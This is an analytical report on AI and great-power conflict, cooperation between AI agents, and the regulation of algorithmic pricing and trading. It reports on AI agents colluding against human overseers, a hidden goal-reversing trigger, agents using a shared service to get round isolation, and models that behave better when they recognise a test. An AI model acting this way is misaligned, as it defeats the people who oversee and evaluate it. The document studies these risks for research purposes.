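AI could also cause a war through Fearon's commitment problem between a declining power and a rising rival. Suppose a prize of 100 is at stake in each of two periods, and the declining power, A, has a 0.8 chance of winning a war now but only a 0.2 chance in the second period. A war now would settle both periods and cost each side 10, so fighting now is worth 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 to A.

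To keep the peace, B could give A the whole prize in the first period. But in the second period B could expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 from fighting, so it would leave A no more than 30. Peace therefore gives A at most 130, so A attacks. The war is worth only 30 to B, and both would be better off if B gave A 160 of the 200 over the two periods. B would promise this, but A knows that B will have no reason to keep the promise once B is stronger.

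Small changes to the example restore peace. If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.4, B would let A have up to 50 in the second period, and A could get as much from peace as the 150 it would get from war. Peace could also match war for A if fighting cost each side 20 instead of 10. If A were unsure whether its position would worsen, it would gain from attacking only if it thought the decline was more than two-thirds likely.

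A government that expects a rival to reach AGI first may see itself as the declining power. The rival's economy could grow at unprecedented speed, and its military might learn to track or disable nuclear forces. Either China or the United States could see itself this way, because China might fear an American lead in AI while the United States fears China's faster economic growth.

Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* examines whether such fears could lead to war. It develops a framework of the conditions that create pressure for a preventive attack and applies it to AGI. According to a RAND summary reprinted in UNDEF's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about AGI may lead leaders to imagine the worst and attack, or to refuse to take a huge risk over a danger they cannot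 see clearly.

Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2025), commenting on a later version of Burdette and Demelash's work, raises a problem for people who advise governments. Convincing leaders that AI will transform the world may lead them to take its dangers seriously, but it may also give them a reason to attack a rival that is ahead.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think that states will not wait for a rival to gain a decisive lead. Their report *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each great power is ready to disable any AI project that threatens to give another lasting dominance. The methods range from secretly spoiling a training run to bombing a data centre. They compare this to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither side dared launch a nuclear attack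 because the other could still destroy it in return. They argue that no state will try to win the race if every attempt provokes sabotage.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks threats to sabotage a rival's AI development would make war more likely. He argues that neither the United States nor China could destroy the hundreds of AI facilities in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious point in AI development at which to attack. A country that reached superintelligence before its rival acted could protect itself from sabotage, so both would have reason to hurry. He adds that the Cold War comparison is backwards, because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first.

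Unreliable intelligence makes this especially dangerous. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is close to a decisive lead. Spies detect such a lead 90% of the time, and raise a false alarm in 10% of the years when there isn't one. An alarm would be correct only 32% of the time. A in the earlier example needs to be at least two-thirds sure before attacking, so it should not attack on that evidence, but a frightened leader might not do the calculation.

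The argument for sabotage is also partly a prediction about what states will do, and showing that a policy is dangerous doesn't prove that governments will avoid it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does. Adding "wonder weapons", the option to strike first and even repeated play makes the rivalry worse. The threat of retaliation usually helps sustain cooperation in repeated games, but a country that loses the race for AGI may never get a chance to retaliate.

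Cooperation becomes possible in Root's model when he adds dangers that build up for both countries, such as misaligned AI or the spread of dangerous capabilities to others. This is encouraging for people who worry about extinction, because the risk they care about most may also give rivals a reason to cooperate, but only if both governments believe the danger is real.

Mazarr proposes an alternative he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make such attacks less useful. Each would watch the other's progress closely, keep investing so as not to fall far behind, and disperse and harden its facilities. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly want the United States to make its AI industry resilient and to prepare for a rival's new weapons,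 without relying on winning or slowing the race.

In the example, resilience keeps A's chance of winning from falling so far and makes a preventive attack less likely to succeed. But Mazarr's proposals partly conflict with each other. Hiding facilities to protect them from attack also hides them from observers who want to know whether a country is keeping its promises. And a promise not to attack is worth little on its own, as Mazarr recognises, because a government that came to expect defeat would have a strong reason to break it.

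### Reasons to expect no attack

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and earlier in some fields than in others. If so, no single moment would force a rival to choose between war and permanent defeat. New scientific ideas would still need testing, and factories would need time to build new weapons. He reports that Chinese experts do not see a moment of decisive disadvantage approaching. He allows that one sudden breakthrough could change this, so his argument depends on a forecast of how AI will develop.

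Fearon argues in a RAND volume, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), that nuclear deterrence may hold even after a sudden AI breakthrough. To escape retaliation, a country with AGI would have to destroy nearly all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once or intercept nearly all of those the enemy launched. The enemy could make this harder by using decoys, moving its weapons at random, disconnecting their controls from outside networks or finding other ways to deliver them. The attacker could never fully test its plan beforehand. In Fearon's view, even a country with a huge economic and military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

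If he is right, AI makes the decline in the two-period example much smaller than leaders may fear, and nuclear weapons make the losses from fighting far greater than 20. Either could be enough to keep the peace. He is more worried that AGI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction. That is also an extinction risk, but research on bargaining between states would do little to reduce it.

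Burdette and other RAND researchers considered six ways AI could cause a war and concluded that it probably would not. Hendrycks and his co-authors think such a war is much more likely. The disagreement is partly about what governments will notice and believe. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects China to track American AI development closely, and doubts that American projects could keep their technical progress secret. But it notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that larger language models will lead to superintelligence. A government that does not believe its rival is close to superintelligence has no reason to start a war to stop it.

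Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND volume, points out that a mistaken belief could be enough to cause an attack. A leader who thinks a rival is about to neutralise his nuclear weapons may strike even if Fearon is right that nobody can do it. The sceptics have good reasons to consider preventive war unlikely, but those reasons will restrain leaders only if leaders know and accept them.

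### Which cooperative AI research would help

Most of these routes to war depend on decisions by human leaders, so the last factor, R, depends on how much technical research can influence those decisions. 80,000 Hours thinks the next great-power war is more likely to start by deliberate choice than by accident. It lists five explanations from the economist Chris Blattman for why leaders choose war, and AI conflict research is much more relevant to some of them than to others.

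| Why leaders choose war | What AI conflict research could add |
|---|---|
| They gain from war while others bear the costs | Almost nothing |
| They want revenge, honour or status | Almost nothing |
| They are uncertain about a rival's strength or resolve | Ways to prove facts about an AI system without revealing its secrets |
| They cannot trust a rival to keep an agreement | Ways to check that a rival is keeping to limits on AI |
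| They misjudge a rival | Tests of whether AI advisers make leaders more aggressive, and tools that help people negotiate |

Better information can make war more likely. Suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that its position will collapse in the second period. It is not sure enough to attack, so there is no war. If inspectors then reveal the truth, A will attack if it learns that collapse is certain, which raises the chance of war from zero to 50%.

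Research on verification is therefore most useful when it helps states check limits on what their rivals build. If B could prove that it was complying with an agreement that kept A's later chance of winning at 0.4 or above, A would not need to attack. A method that only measured B's lead could frighten A into war. AI conflict researchers often treat private information and commitment as separate problems, but here solving only the private information problem could be worse than solving neither.

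Verification will be difficult. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the RAND volume that civilian and military AI are so alike that inspectors would have to look deep into a country's economic and military secrets to tell them apart. They suggest that leading states and companies agree on standards, such as distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks, that make military systems recognisable. Technical researchers could develop and test these standards. Companies might accept them in return for government contracts or market access, but governments would still have to negotiate the agreement.

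Other useful work involves people more than software. According to a RAND newsletter, the United States and China will not cooperate on AGI without deliberate diplomacy. Founders Pledge recommends "Track II" talks, which it considers highly neglected. In these talks, scientists, businesspeople and others outside government discuss shared problems, and AI conflict researchers could join them to explain which commitments are technically possible. Crisis hotlines and rules for reporting AI accidents would also help, since a country whose training run failed might otherwise blame sabotage by a rival. These measures need technical advice but little new theory about how AI agents bargain.

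Research on negotiation between agents would matter more if governments began to let AI systems make or carry out agreements. Until then, a better bargaining algorithm would do little to stop a preventive war, because B can already find a good offer, the 160–40 split, but cannot convince A that it will honour the deal.

Suppose verification and tests of AI advisers are relevant to half of the AI-related risk, governments adopt them in a tenth of cases, and adoption cuts the relevant risk by a fifth. R is then 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1%, the middle value in the table. If other researchers would have developed the same methods in half of those cases, R falls to 0.5%. Reaching 5% would require governments to adopt the methods far more often, which depends mostly on politics.

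Someone focused on extinction also has to compare this work with more direct ways of preventing a catastrophe. 80,000 Hours guesses that reducing the chance of great-power conflict is at least ten times as hard as reducing a specific risk, such as a biological catastrophe, by the same proportion. Less conflict would lower five risks at once, but if the five were equally large, working on conflict would do at most half as much good as putting the same effort into one of them directly. Clare stresses that this calculation is very rough. It is a stronger argument against general work on international relations than against work on verifying limits on AI, since verification could also let rival governments slow a dangerous project without fearing that the other would race ahead.

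## Whether lessons from present systems carry over to advanced AI

The extinction-focused case is about AI systems more powerful than today's, but nearly all the evidence on how AI agents treat one another comes from pricing programs, trading software and current language models. People who only want to prevent overcharging or break-ins can use that evidence directly. Anyone who uses it to predict how advanced AI systems will bargain also needs a reason to think those systems will behave the same way.

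### What could carry over

| What researchers have learned | It carries over if | It fails if |
|---|---|---|
| A causal mechanism, such as the threat of a price war | Advanced agents face the same incentives | They gain an ability that changes the incentives |
| A way of measuring behaviour, such as a repeated game | Irrelevant details don't affect the result | Models react to the test itself |
| A safeguard or institution, such as a trading halt | It works without anyone understanding the agents | The agents can get around it |
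| A fact about one model, such as how often it cooperates | The developer keeps the same training | A new version replaces the model |

The two petrol stations illustrate the first row. Their threshold for keeping prices high, a discount factor of 5/9, depends only on the profits, so a far more intelligent seller would face the same threshold. But if the sellers could bind themselves with a secret contract, even those too impatient to meet the threshold could keep prices high.

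How well a safeguard works depends on what agents can reach. The five-second trading halt in 2010 affected every program that traded E-minis because they all had to use one exchange. OpenAI's attempt to isolate its agents failed because the agents used a shared software service as a message board.

Multiplying every payoff in a game by ten doesn't change which choices are sensible, but *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) finds that such rescaling changes how often language models cooperate, and that the effect differs between models and between languages. A cooperation rate measured at only one scale may therefore reveal little.

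Facts about particular models go out of date fastest. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 standard games. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50% of the time and GPT-5 Mini only 6%. Affonso warns that a company switching from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get an agent that defects 33 times as often. By these figures it would defect less than twice as often, which is still a large change for a company that expected its agent to behave as before.

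### When separately trained agents meet

A finding is more likely to carry over to advanced AI if it comes from the structure of a game than from the behavior of one model. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov et al., 2021) reports a good example, the Center on Long-Term Risk's experiment with the concert game.

In their version, if both players choose Bach, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2, and if they choose differently, neither gets anything. Bach gives the larger total, and Stravinsky gives the more equal split. Tossing a coin between the two concerts gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the highest product (4.5, compared with 4 for either concert alone). Economists have defended all three standards as fair.

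Besides LOLA, the researchers used a form of tit-for-tat, which cooperates until it detects that its partner is cheating. Separately trained agents usually cooperated in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in a coin-collecting game, which each have one obvious cooperative outcome. The repeated concert game and a modified coin game have several cooperative outcomes. In these games, separately trained agents did slightly worse than agents trained together if they had the same standard of fairness, and much worse if their standards differed. Some tit-for-tat agents treated an opponent's attempt to be fair as cheating and punished it.

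More intelligence would not necessarily prevent agents from committing to incompatible standards, since intelligent agents can still disagree about what is fair. Flexibility helps more. Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a list of acceptable standards and let it switch when its partner followed a different one. The agents then failed to coordinate only if their lists had nothing in common. However, flexible agents can be exploited. Suppose two agents want to attend a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. An agent that accepts either concert will end up at Stravinsky whenever its partner accepts only Stravinsky. Owners can therefore gain by using stubborn agents, and if both do so, their agents may again make incompatible commitments.

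The agents in this experiment knew each other's payoffs and had an accurate model of the game. Real agents often won't have this information, which should make agreement harder. But language models from different developers learn from much of the same human writing, so they may already share conventions, an advantage the experiment's agents lacked.

Some recent results support this more hopeful view. In negotiations where the agents' goals clashed, *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) found a joint efficiency of 79.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 paired with GPT-5 Mini, compared with 63.7% for two copies of Sonnet and 68.2% for two copies of GPT-5 Mini. The advantage of mixed pairs shrank when their goals were more compatible. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested mixed teams at Hanabi, a card game in which all players share one goal. Teams combining Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini scored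 between what each model scored with copies of itself. Older learning agents, by contrast, usually do far worse with strangers than with their training partners.

Neither experiment closely matches the concert game, since the negotiators could talk and the Hanabi players had no conflict of interest. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) comes closer. It tested copies of one model in single-round games without communication, and each was told it was playing against another copy. In most two-player games, several models scored above the level predicted by a standard game-theoretic equilibrium. In a game like Bach or Stravinsky, however, the players want to match but prefer different outcomes, and knowing that they think exactly alike doesn't tell them which one should give way. Openly available models scored below the equilibrium level in that game.

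Part of this weakness may be easy to fix. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model coordinated significantly better when asked to predict its partner's move before choosing its own. The model could apparently predict its partner's move but did not use the prediction unless prompted.

### The super-cooperative AGI hypothesis

Under Allan Dafoe's super-cooperative AGI hypothesis, skill at cooperation will grow with general ability until AGI systems can solve even global coordination problems. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that if the hypothesis is true, people can concentrate on making AGI safe and aligned, and leave those problems to AGI.

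Dafoe gave several reasons to doubt that lessons from present systems carry over to advanced AI. Humans share a biology and much of their culture, so they can often guess what others want. AI systems might have much stranger goals. For example, an AI might accept an even chance of doubling its wealth or losing everything, which few people would. It is also unclear why an AI system would let a rival examine its inner workings during a negotiation.

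He also distinguishes skill at cooperation from niceness. Chatbots are usually nice to their users, but someone who sends an agent to make a deal wants it to be loyal rather than generous. The distinction matters because most experiments measure how often a model chooses to cooperate, which could reflect either skill or niceness.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) compared OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, with GPT-4o, which does not. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds of a game models could see. Their results, and Affonso's, point in different directions:

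| Comparison | Weaker, older or non-reasoning model | Stronger, newer or reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| *Spontaneous Giving*: Prisoner's Dilemma | GPT-4o, 95% | o1, 16% |
| *Spontaneous Giving*: contributing to a shared fund | GPT-4o, 96% | o1, 20% |
| *The Memory Curse*: Prisoner's Dilemma, 80 past rounds visible | GPT-OSS-20B, 25% | GPT-OSS-120B, 100% |
| Affonso: Google models | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 8% | Gemini 3 Flash, 57% |
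| Affonso: OpenAI models | GPT-4o Mini, 50% | GPT-5 Nano, 1.5% |

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models often failed to sustain contributions to a shared fund, while other models did better. But defecting always earns more in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a model that defects there may understand the game well and just be less generous.

Repeated games are a better test of skill. In Affonso's ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets nothing. Against an opponent that starts by cooperating and then copies the player's last move, constant defection earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14, while cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32. GPT-5 Nano cooperated after only 2% of its opponents' cooperative moves, so it would score less than half of the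 possible total against this opponent. Gemini 3 Pro came closer to the best strategy, cooperating more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the last. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, which gives its opponent more than Gemini's defection does but earns less for itself.

Affonso found that the two small Claude Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time and the larger Claude models about 70%, and suggests that larger models cooperate more. However, the larger models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial of each combination, while the Haiku models also played against other language models. The difference in opponents could explain some of the gap. GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Flash played in the same set of matches, so the gap between their cooperation rates, 1.5% and 57%, is better evidence that developers' training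 choices matter.

Results from experiments that measure joint gains are also mixed. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), players divided items without communicating, and GPT-OSS-120B did better for itself and for the pair than the 20-billion-parameter version. Giving the models more time to reason did not help. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* found that model size did not predict success, and *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) found that stronger models can make a group worse off when resources are scarce.

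These results are evidence against the idea that any increase in ability brings more cooperation. They are much weaker evidence about AGI, which might be able to make agreements that present models cannot.

### Agents that can read each other's programs

Advanced agents might cooperate better by inspecting each other's code. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is fragile, because changing one character in a copy ends the cooperation. A sturdier program searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. Critch and colleagues proved that two such programs cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each program's choice depends on the other's.

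Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, extended this work to programs that know only some facts about their opponents. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased both how much cooperation could last and how much emerged as successful programs spread. Mutual defection also remained stable, because a program gains nothing by cooperating with one that always defects. The researchers treat cooperation here as collusion against human overseers, so they see limiting what agents know about each other as a possible safeguard. But very little knowledge might be enough for collusion, since *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can induce language models to cooperate.

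Language models can write and read short programs, though they can't yet prove theorems about each other's billions of parameters. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs for playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, answered correctly about 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. If two agents each had an independent 88% chance of reading the other correctly, both would do so only 77% of the time. Newer models can probably do better, but an irreversible agreement would require far fewer mistakes.

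Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of Kimi K2, an openly available model, write programs to play against each other. Over ten rounds, each agent could revise its program after seeing its opponent's previous one. The researchers told some agents to maximize their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive when useful. They then simulated populations in which successful types became more common. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of honest agents could last, and so could a population of deceivers. In a game about collecting coins, the agents told only to maximize their score displaced both.

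The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they came to rely on simple rules like tit-for-tat, which needs only the record of past moves. The experiment therefore doesn't show that readable code caused the cooperation. Running the same games with the code hidden would help test whether it did.

In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) replaced code with strategies written in ordinary English. One player reads the other's strategy, then either splits a sum equally or keeps it all. Claude Opus 4.6 judges which of these the player's own strategy requires. Of nine strategies, "always share" and "always take" finished last. The winner shared with exactly those players who would share with it. When two copies of this strategy met, sharing and taking were both consistent with it, and Claude chose sharing.

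This is encouraging, but Glass's rules guarantee that players follow the strategies they publish, whereas a real agent could publish one strategy and follow another. Dafoe adds that even an agent that let others inspect its inner workings could hide a trigger that reverses its goals, making everything they had learned misleading.

He also suggests a variation on Clifton's idea of copies that inspect each other privately. Two AI agents would bargain in a sealed box that reveals only a proposed deal or that there is none. The box would protect their secrets, but it would not make either party keep the deal.

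The evidence also doesn't cover threats that take a long time to prepare. An advanced agent might spend months gaining control of something its target needs before making a demand. Present bargaining agents can usually threaten only to walk away, and even the simulated nuclear crises gave both sides their weapons from the start. None of these experiments shows whether an agent would choose to build up such leverage, or whether its target would notice in time.

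### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose an agent makes reckless threats in 20% of real disputes, recognises nine in ten tests, and never makes such threats in the tests it recognises. Testers will see reckless threats in only 2% of trials. A more capable model that recognised every test would make none in trials, even if its behaviour in real disputes had not changed.

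Recognising that a scenario is simulated could also make a model look worse than it is. A model that knows it is playing a war game may try to win, and choose a nuclear strike that it would not recommend to a real government. Researchers therefore can't correct for the effect of recognition by assuming that models always behave worse in real situations than in simulated ones.

Results from well-known games are especially hard to interpret. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner note that strategies like tit-for-tat appear often in training data, so a model that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma well may be reproducing that data. Their coin game has no well-known solution, and cooperative agents persisted less well in it. Unfamiliar games are therefore better tests of skill, but a model might still detect the test. Researchers could hide tests among ordinary tasks and compare the results with records of the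 same model's commercial negotiations.

### How much each case counts

The ratings below concern bargaining among advanced AI systems. A case can be strong evidence of present harm and still say nothing about that.

| Case | Evidence about advanced AI | Experiment that would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Separately trained learning agents | Strong evidence that cooperative agents can fail to agree, weak evidence about how often | Repeat the concert game with increasingly capable models from different developers |
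| Pricing software | Weak, because sellers kept prices high without negotiating how to divide the gain | Give sellers different costs, so that each prefers a different high price |
| Flash crashes | None, because the trading programs did not bargain | Let learning traders propose a joint pause during a simulated crash |
| Simulated nuclear crises | Weak, because the scoring rewarded escalation | Replay each crisis with a settlement that both sides prefer to war |
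| Attack on Hugging Face | None, because the agents mostly wanted the same thing | Give groups of copies opposing goals and see whether they still help each other |
| Agents that buy and sell | Weak, but the most direct | Track missed deals across several generations of models |

The table omits the history of great-power war because that history is evidence about human leaders. It would become more relevant if governments let AI systems negotiate for them.

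The super-cooperative hypothesis needs a test that separates skill from niceness. Researchers could repeat the bicycle sale with agents that disagree about the fair price. They could use several generations of models and pair agents from the same developer and from different ones. They could also vary whether the agents can inspect each other or make binding offers, and whether their owners tell them to be firm.

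If missed deals fell towards zero as models improved, even between firm agents from different developers, the hypothesis would look much more plausible and much of the research on bargaining could wait. If they fell only when agents could make binding offers, researchers should work on commitment. If they fell only between agents from the same developer, developers would need to agree on bargaining standards before deploying their agents. Testing threats would require a longer experiment, in which agents have simulated months to gain leverage over each other and can threaten something worse than walking away.

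## How neglected the problem is, given existing law and funding

Before funding work to track missed deals across several generations of models, a funder has to ask whether someone else would pay for it anyway. Neglectedness is how little attention and money a problem receives relative to its size. It matters because the first people to work on a problem usually take the easiest opportunities. If every doubling of a field's spending does the same amount of good, an extra $1 million does about 90 times as much good in a field that spends $5 million a year as in an equally important field that spends $500 million.

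AI conflict research looks extremely neglected if we count only the researchers who use that name. But dealing with many of the harms that automated agents already cause is the job of competition authorities, financial regulators or diplomats, who have far more money than these researchers and can compel companies to change.

### Why tacit collusion is usually lawful

The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, and California's Cartwright Act both prohibit agreements that restrain trade, as Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* explains. Petrol station owners who agree on a price break the law even if software then sets it. In 2015 an online poster seller pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing prices with competitors through pricing software. But tacit collusion involves no agreement, and the US Supreme Court wrote in 1993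 that it is not in itself unlawful.

Donald Turner, a law professor who later ran the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, gave the classic defence of this rule in 1962. He argued that any sensible seller in a small market considers how its rivals will react, and that to forbid this, a court would have to order sellers to behave irrationally or set their prices itself. Courts have mostly followed Turner, although Richard Posner, later a judge, replied in 1969 that sellers choose to keep prices high and that penalties could change their choice.

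Turner's argument is weaker for software, because a court can order a company to remove a rival's price from a program's inputs but cannot order a shopkeeper to forget that price. Experiments by Bichler and colleagues suggest that such an order might help in some markets.

American law may also cover conduct that involves no agreement. The Federal Trade Commission can act against "unfair methods of competition" without proving an agreement. In 2023 it sued Amazon, alleging among other things that the company used a program called Nessie to raise prices where the program predicted other shops would follow, earning Amazon more than $1 billion. Amazon denies wrongdoing.

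### What the RealPage case changed

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued it in 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data, which its software used to set their rents. The department also objected to features that limited price cuts and to meetings where competitors shared sensitive information. Landlords allegedly used RealPage to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom flats in three North Carolina metropolitan areas, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

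Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting* (2025) called the RealPage case one of the first to accuse companies of coordinating with competitors through software. The case was less legally novel than that suggests, because landlords had contracts with RealPage and gave it their data. Prosecutors could therefore point to agreements between people and did not have to argue that algorithms had colluded by themselves.

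RealPage settled in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing, and a judge approved the deal in May 2026. Its software can no longer use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent, though RealPage can still train its models on such data once the data is at least 12 months old. RealPage also had to remove or redesign the features that held back price cuts. A monitor will check compliance for three years. The settlement lasts seven years, but the law firm Reed Smith notes that it may end after four if the Justice Department thinks further oversight is unnecessary.

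Renters brought their own cases against RealPage and about 50 of the largest owners and operators of flats. In October 2026 a court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). Greystar, one of the country's largest landlords, separately paid $7 million to several states. North Carolina is still pursuing its own case.

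Enforcement on this scale shows that pricing software is not neglected. But settlements bind only the companies that sign them, and this one does not restrict the use of public data. Critics quoted by Common Dreams, a progressive news site, called it a "sham", arguing that companies can fix prices with public data too. The main restriction on RealPage would not have affected the GPT-4 agents that Fish and colleagues tested, which needed no confidential data.

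### Newer laws in California, New York and Europe

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, regulates the use of "common pricing algorithms" in every industry. These algorithms have at least two users and rely on competitors' data, so two shops that connect the same language model to a feed of each other's prices might be using one. They would break the law only if they used it as part of a conspiracy, or if someone coerced a competitor into following its recommendations. Legislators clarified the rule on coercion after businesses raised concerns, according to the Office of Majority Leader Aguiar-Curry (2025), who wrote the bill. A legal commentary on Mondaq concludes that the law may not forbid anything that was legal before.

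A less prominent change to the Cartwright Act could matter more. Plaintiffs now need to allege only facts that make a conspiracy plausible. According to the California Legislature's analysis, they need not allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. More cases should therefore reach the stage where plaintiffs can demand internal documents. If the seller used a language-model agent, those documents could include the agent's instructions and its notes about avoiding a price war.

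New York has gone further, but only for housing. Under a law in force since December 2025, a landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents using software that coordinates between landlords is treated as having made an unlawful agreement, even without proof that the landlords spoke to each other. The main clause, quoted in *Algorithmic Pricing* (Rosen, 2025), also covers lease renewals and occupancy levels. RealPage has asked a federal court to block the law, arguing that it violates free speech by banning advice. In February 2026, the company was still fighting the state's attempt to have the case dismissed, according to Law360's *RealPage, Inc. v. James*. A victory for RealPage would make it harder for other states to copy New York.

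Courts have been reluctant to infer an agreement between companies from their use of the same software. Hotel guests in Las Vegas sued several hotels that licensed the same company's pricing program, and lost in a federal appeals court in 2025. By then the guests no longer claimed that the hotels had agreed with each other, and the court found that each hotel's contract with the software company did not itself restrain competition.

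EU law is somewhat broader because it prohibits "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In the Eturas case, the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system messaged travel agencies that it would limit their discounts to 3%. The EU's highest court ruled in 2016 that agencies that knew about the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it, for instance by objecting publicly. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a company is responsible for the prices its algorithm sets, as it would be for prices set by an employee. But EU law requires some contact between competitors, and two pricing agents that only watch each other's public prices may never have any.

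Germany's competition authority can avoid this problem. Since 2023 it has been able to order changes in a market after an inquiry finds that competition has seriously and persistently broken down, even if no company has acted illegally. It could use this power against petrol stations whose software keeps margins high, but it would still need economists to gather evidence that the software was responsible.

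### Trading rules apply to AI agents too

After the 2010 flash crash, regulators revised the rules that automatically halt trading. US exchanges now halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. They close for the day if it falls 20%. The earlier rules required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones, which the flash crash did not reach. The 7% threshold triggered four halts in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

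Under a separate rule for single shares, exchanges block trades outside a band around the share's average price over the last five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. Procter & Gamble's share price could hardly have fallen 36% in minutes under this rule.

Pauses in trading can themselves cause problems. On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times, mostly in funds that hold many different shares. Dealers struggled to value a fund while some of the shares it held were not trading, so they quoted poor prices or stopped quoting. US regulators noticed this interaction problem, published the data and changed how trading resumes after a pause.

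The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also regulates the firms behind the orders. Its market access rule, adopted in late 2010, requires brokers to check orders before sending them to an exchange and to reject those that exceed set limits or look like mistakes. The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight Capital. Since 2018, the EU has required firms that trade by algorithm to test their programs, monitor them in real time and be able to cancel all their orders at once.

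British regulators, who kept similar rules after Brexit, applied them to Citigroup. In May 2022 a trader there meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked part of the order and passed the rest to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled it. Several European share indices fell briefly. The regulators fined the bank nearly £62 million in 2024 because its controls should have blocked much more of the order.

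These rules apply regardless of how a program makes its decisions. A language-model agent that sends orders through a broker faces the same limits and pauses as a simple program, so AI trading on the main exchanges is regulated.

The rules also have gaps. EU firms must test whether their trading programs could disrupt a market, but they cannot include competitors' secret programs in the tests. Trading programs that learn to trade less aggressively without communicating, as in the simulations by Dou and colleagues, might break no rule, because there is no agreement and American law on manipulation usually requires proof of intent. In some markets, such as crypto, no authority can halt every exchange at once. Within about a day in October 2025, crypto exchanges automatically closed more than $19 billion of bets made with borrowed money, as forced sales lowered prices and triggered more forced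 sales.

### Military agreements that mostly do not bind

Governments have paid most attention to AI in nuclear decisions. Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Encode, a campaign group that says it helped develop the section, claims in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the section ensures final authorisation stays under human control. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, is weaker, because it combines a "sense of Congress" with a statement of policy and contains no test, penalty or reporting duty.

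Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed human control of nuclear weapons when they met in Lima in November 2024, as Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) mentions. Presidents Trump and Xi went beyond nuclear weapons in November 2026, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he describes an understanding that "no major military operation" should start without a human being involved. No written statement from the talks included it, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

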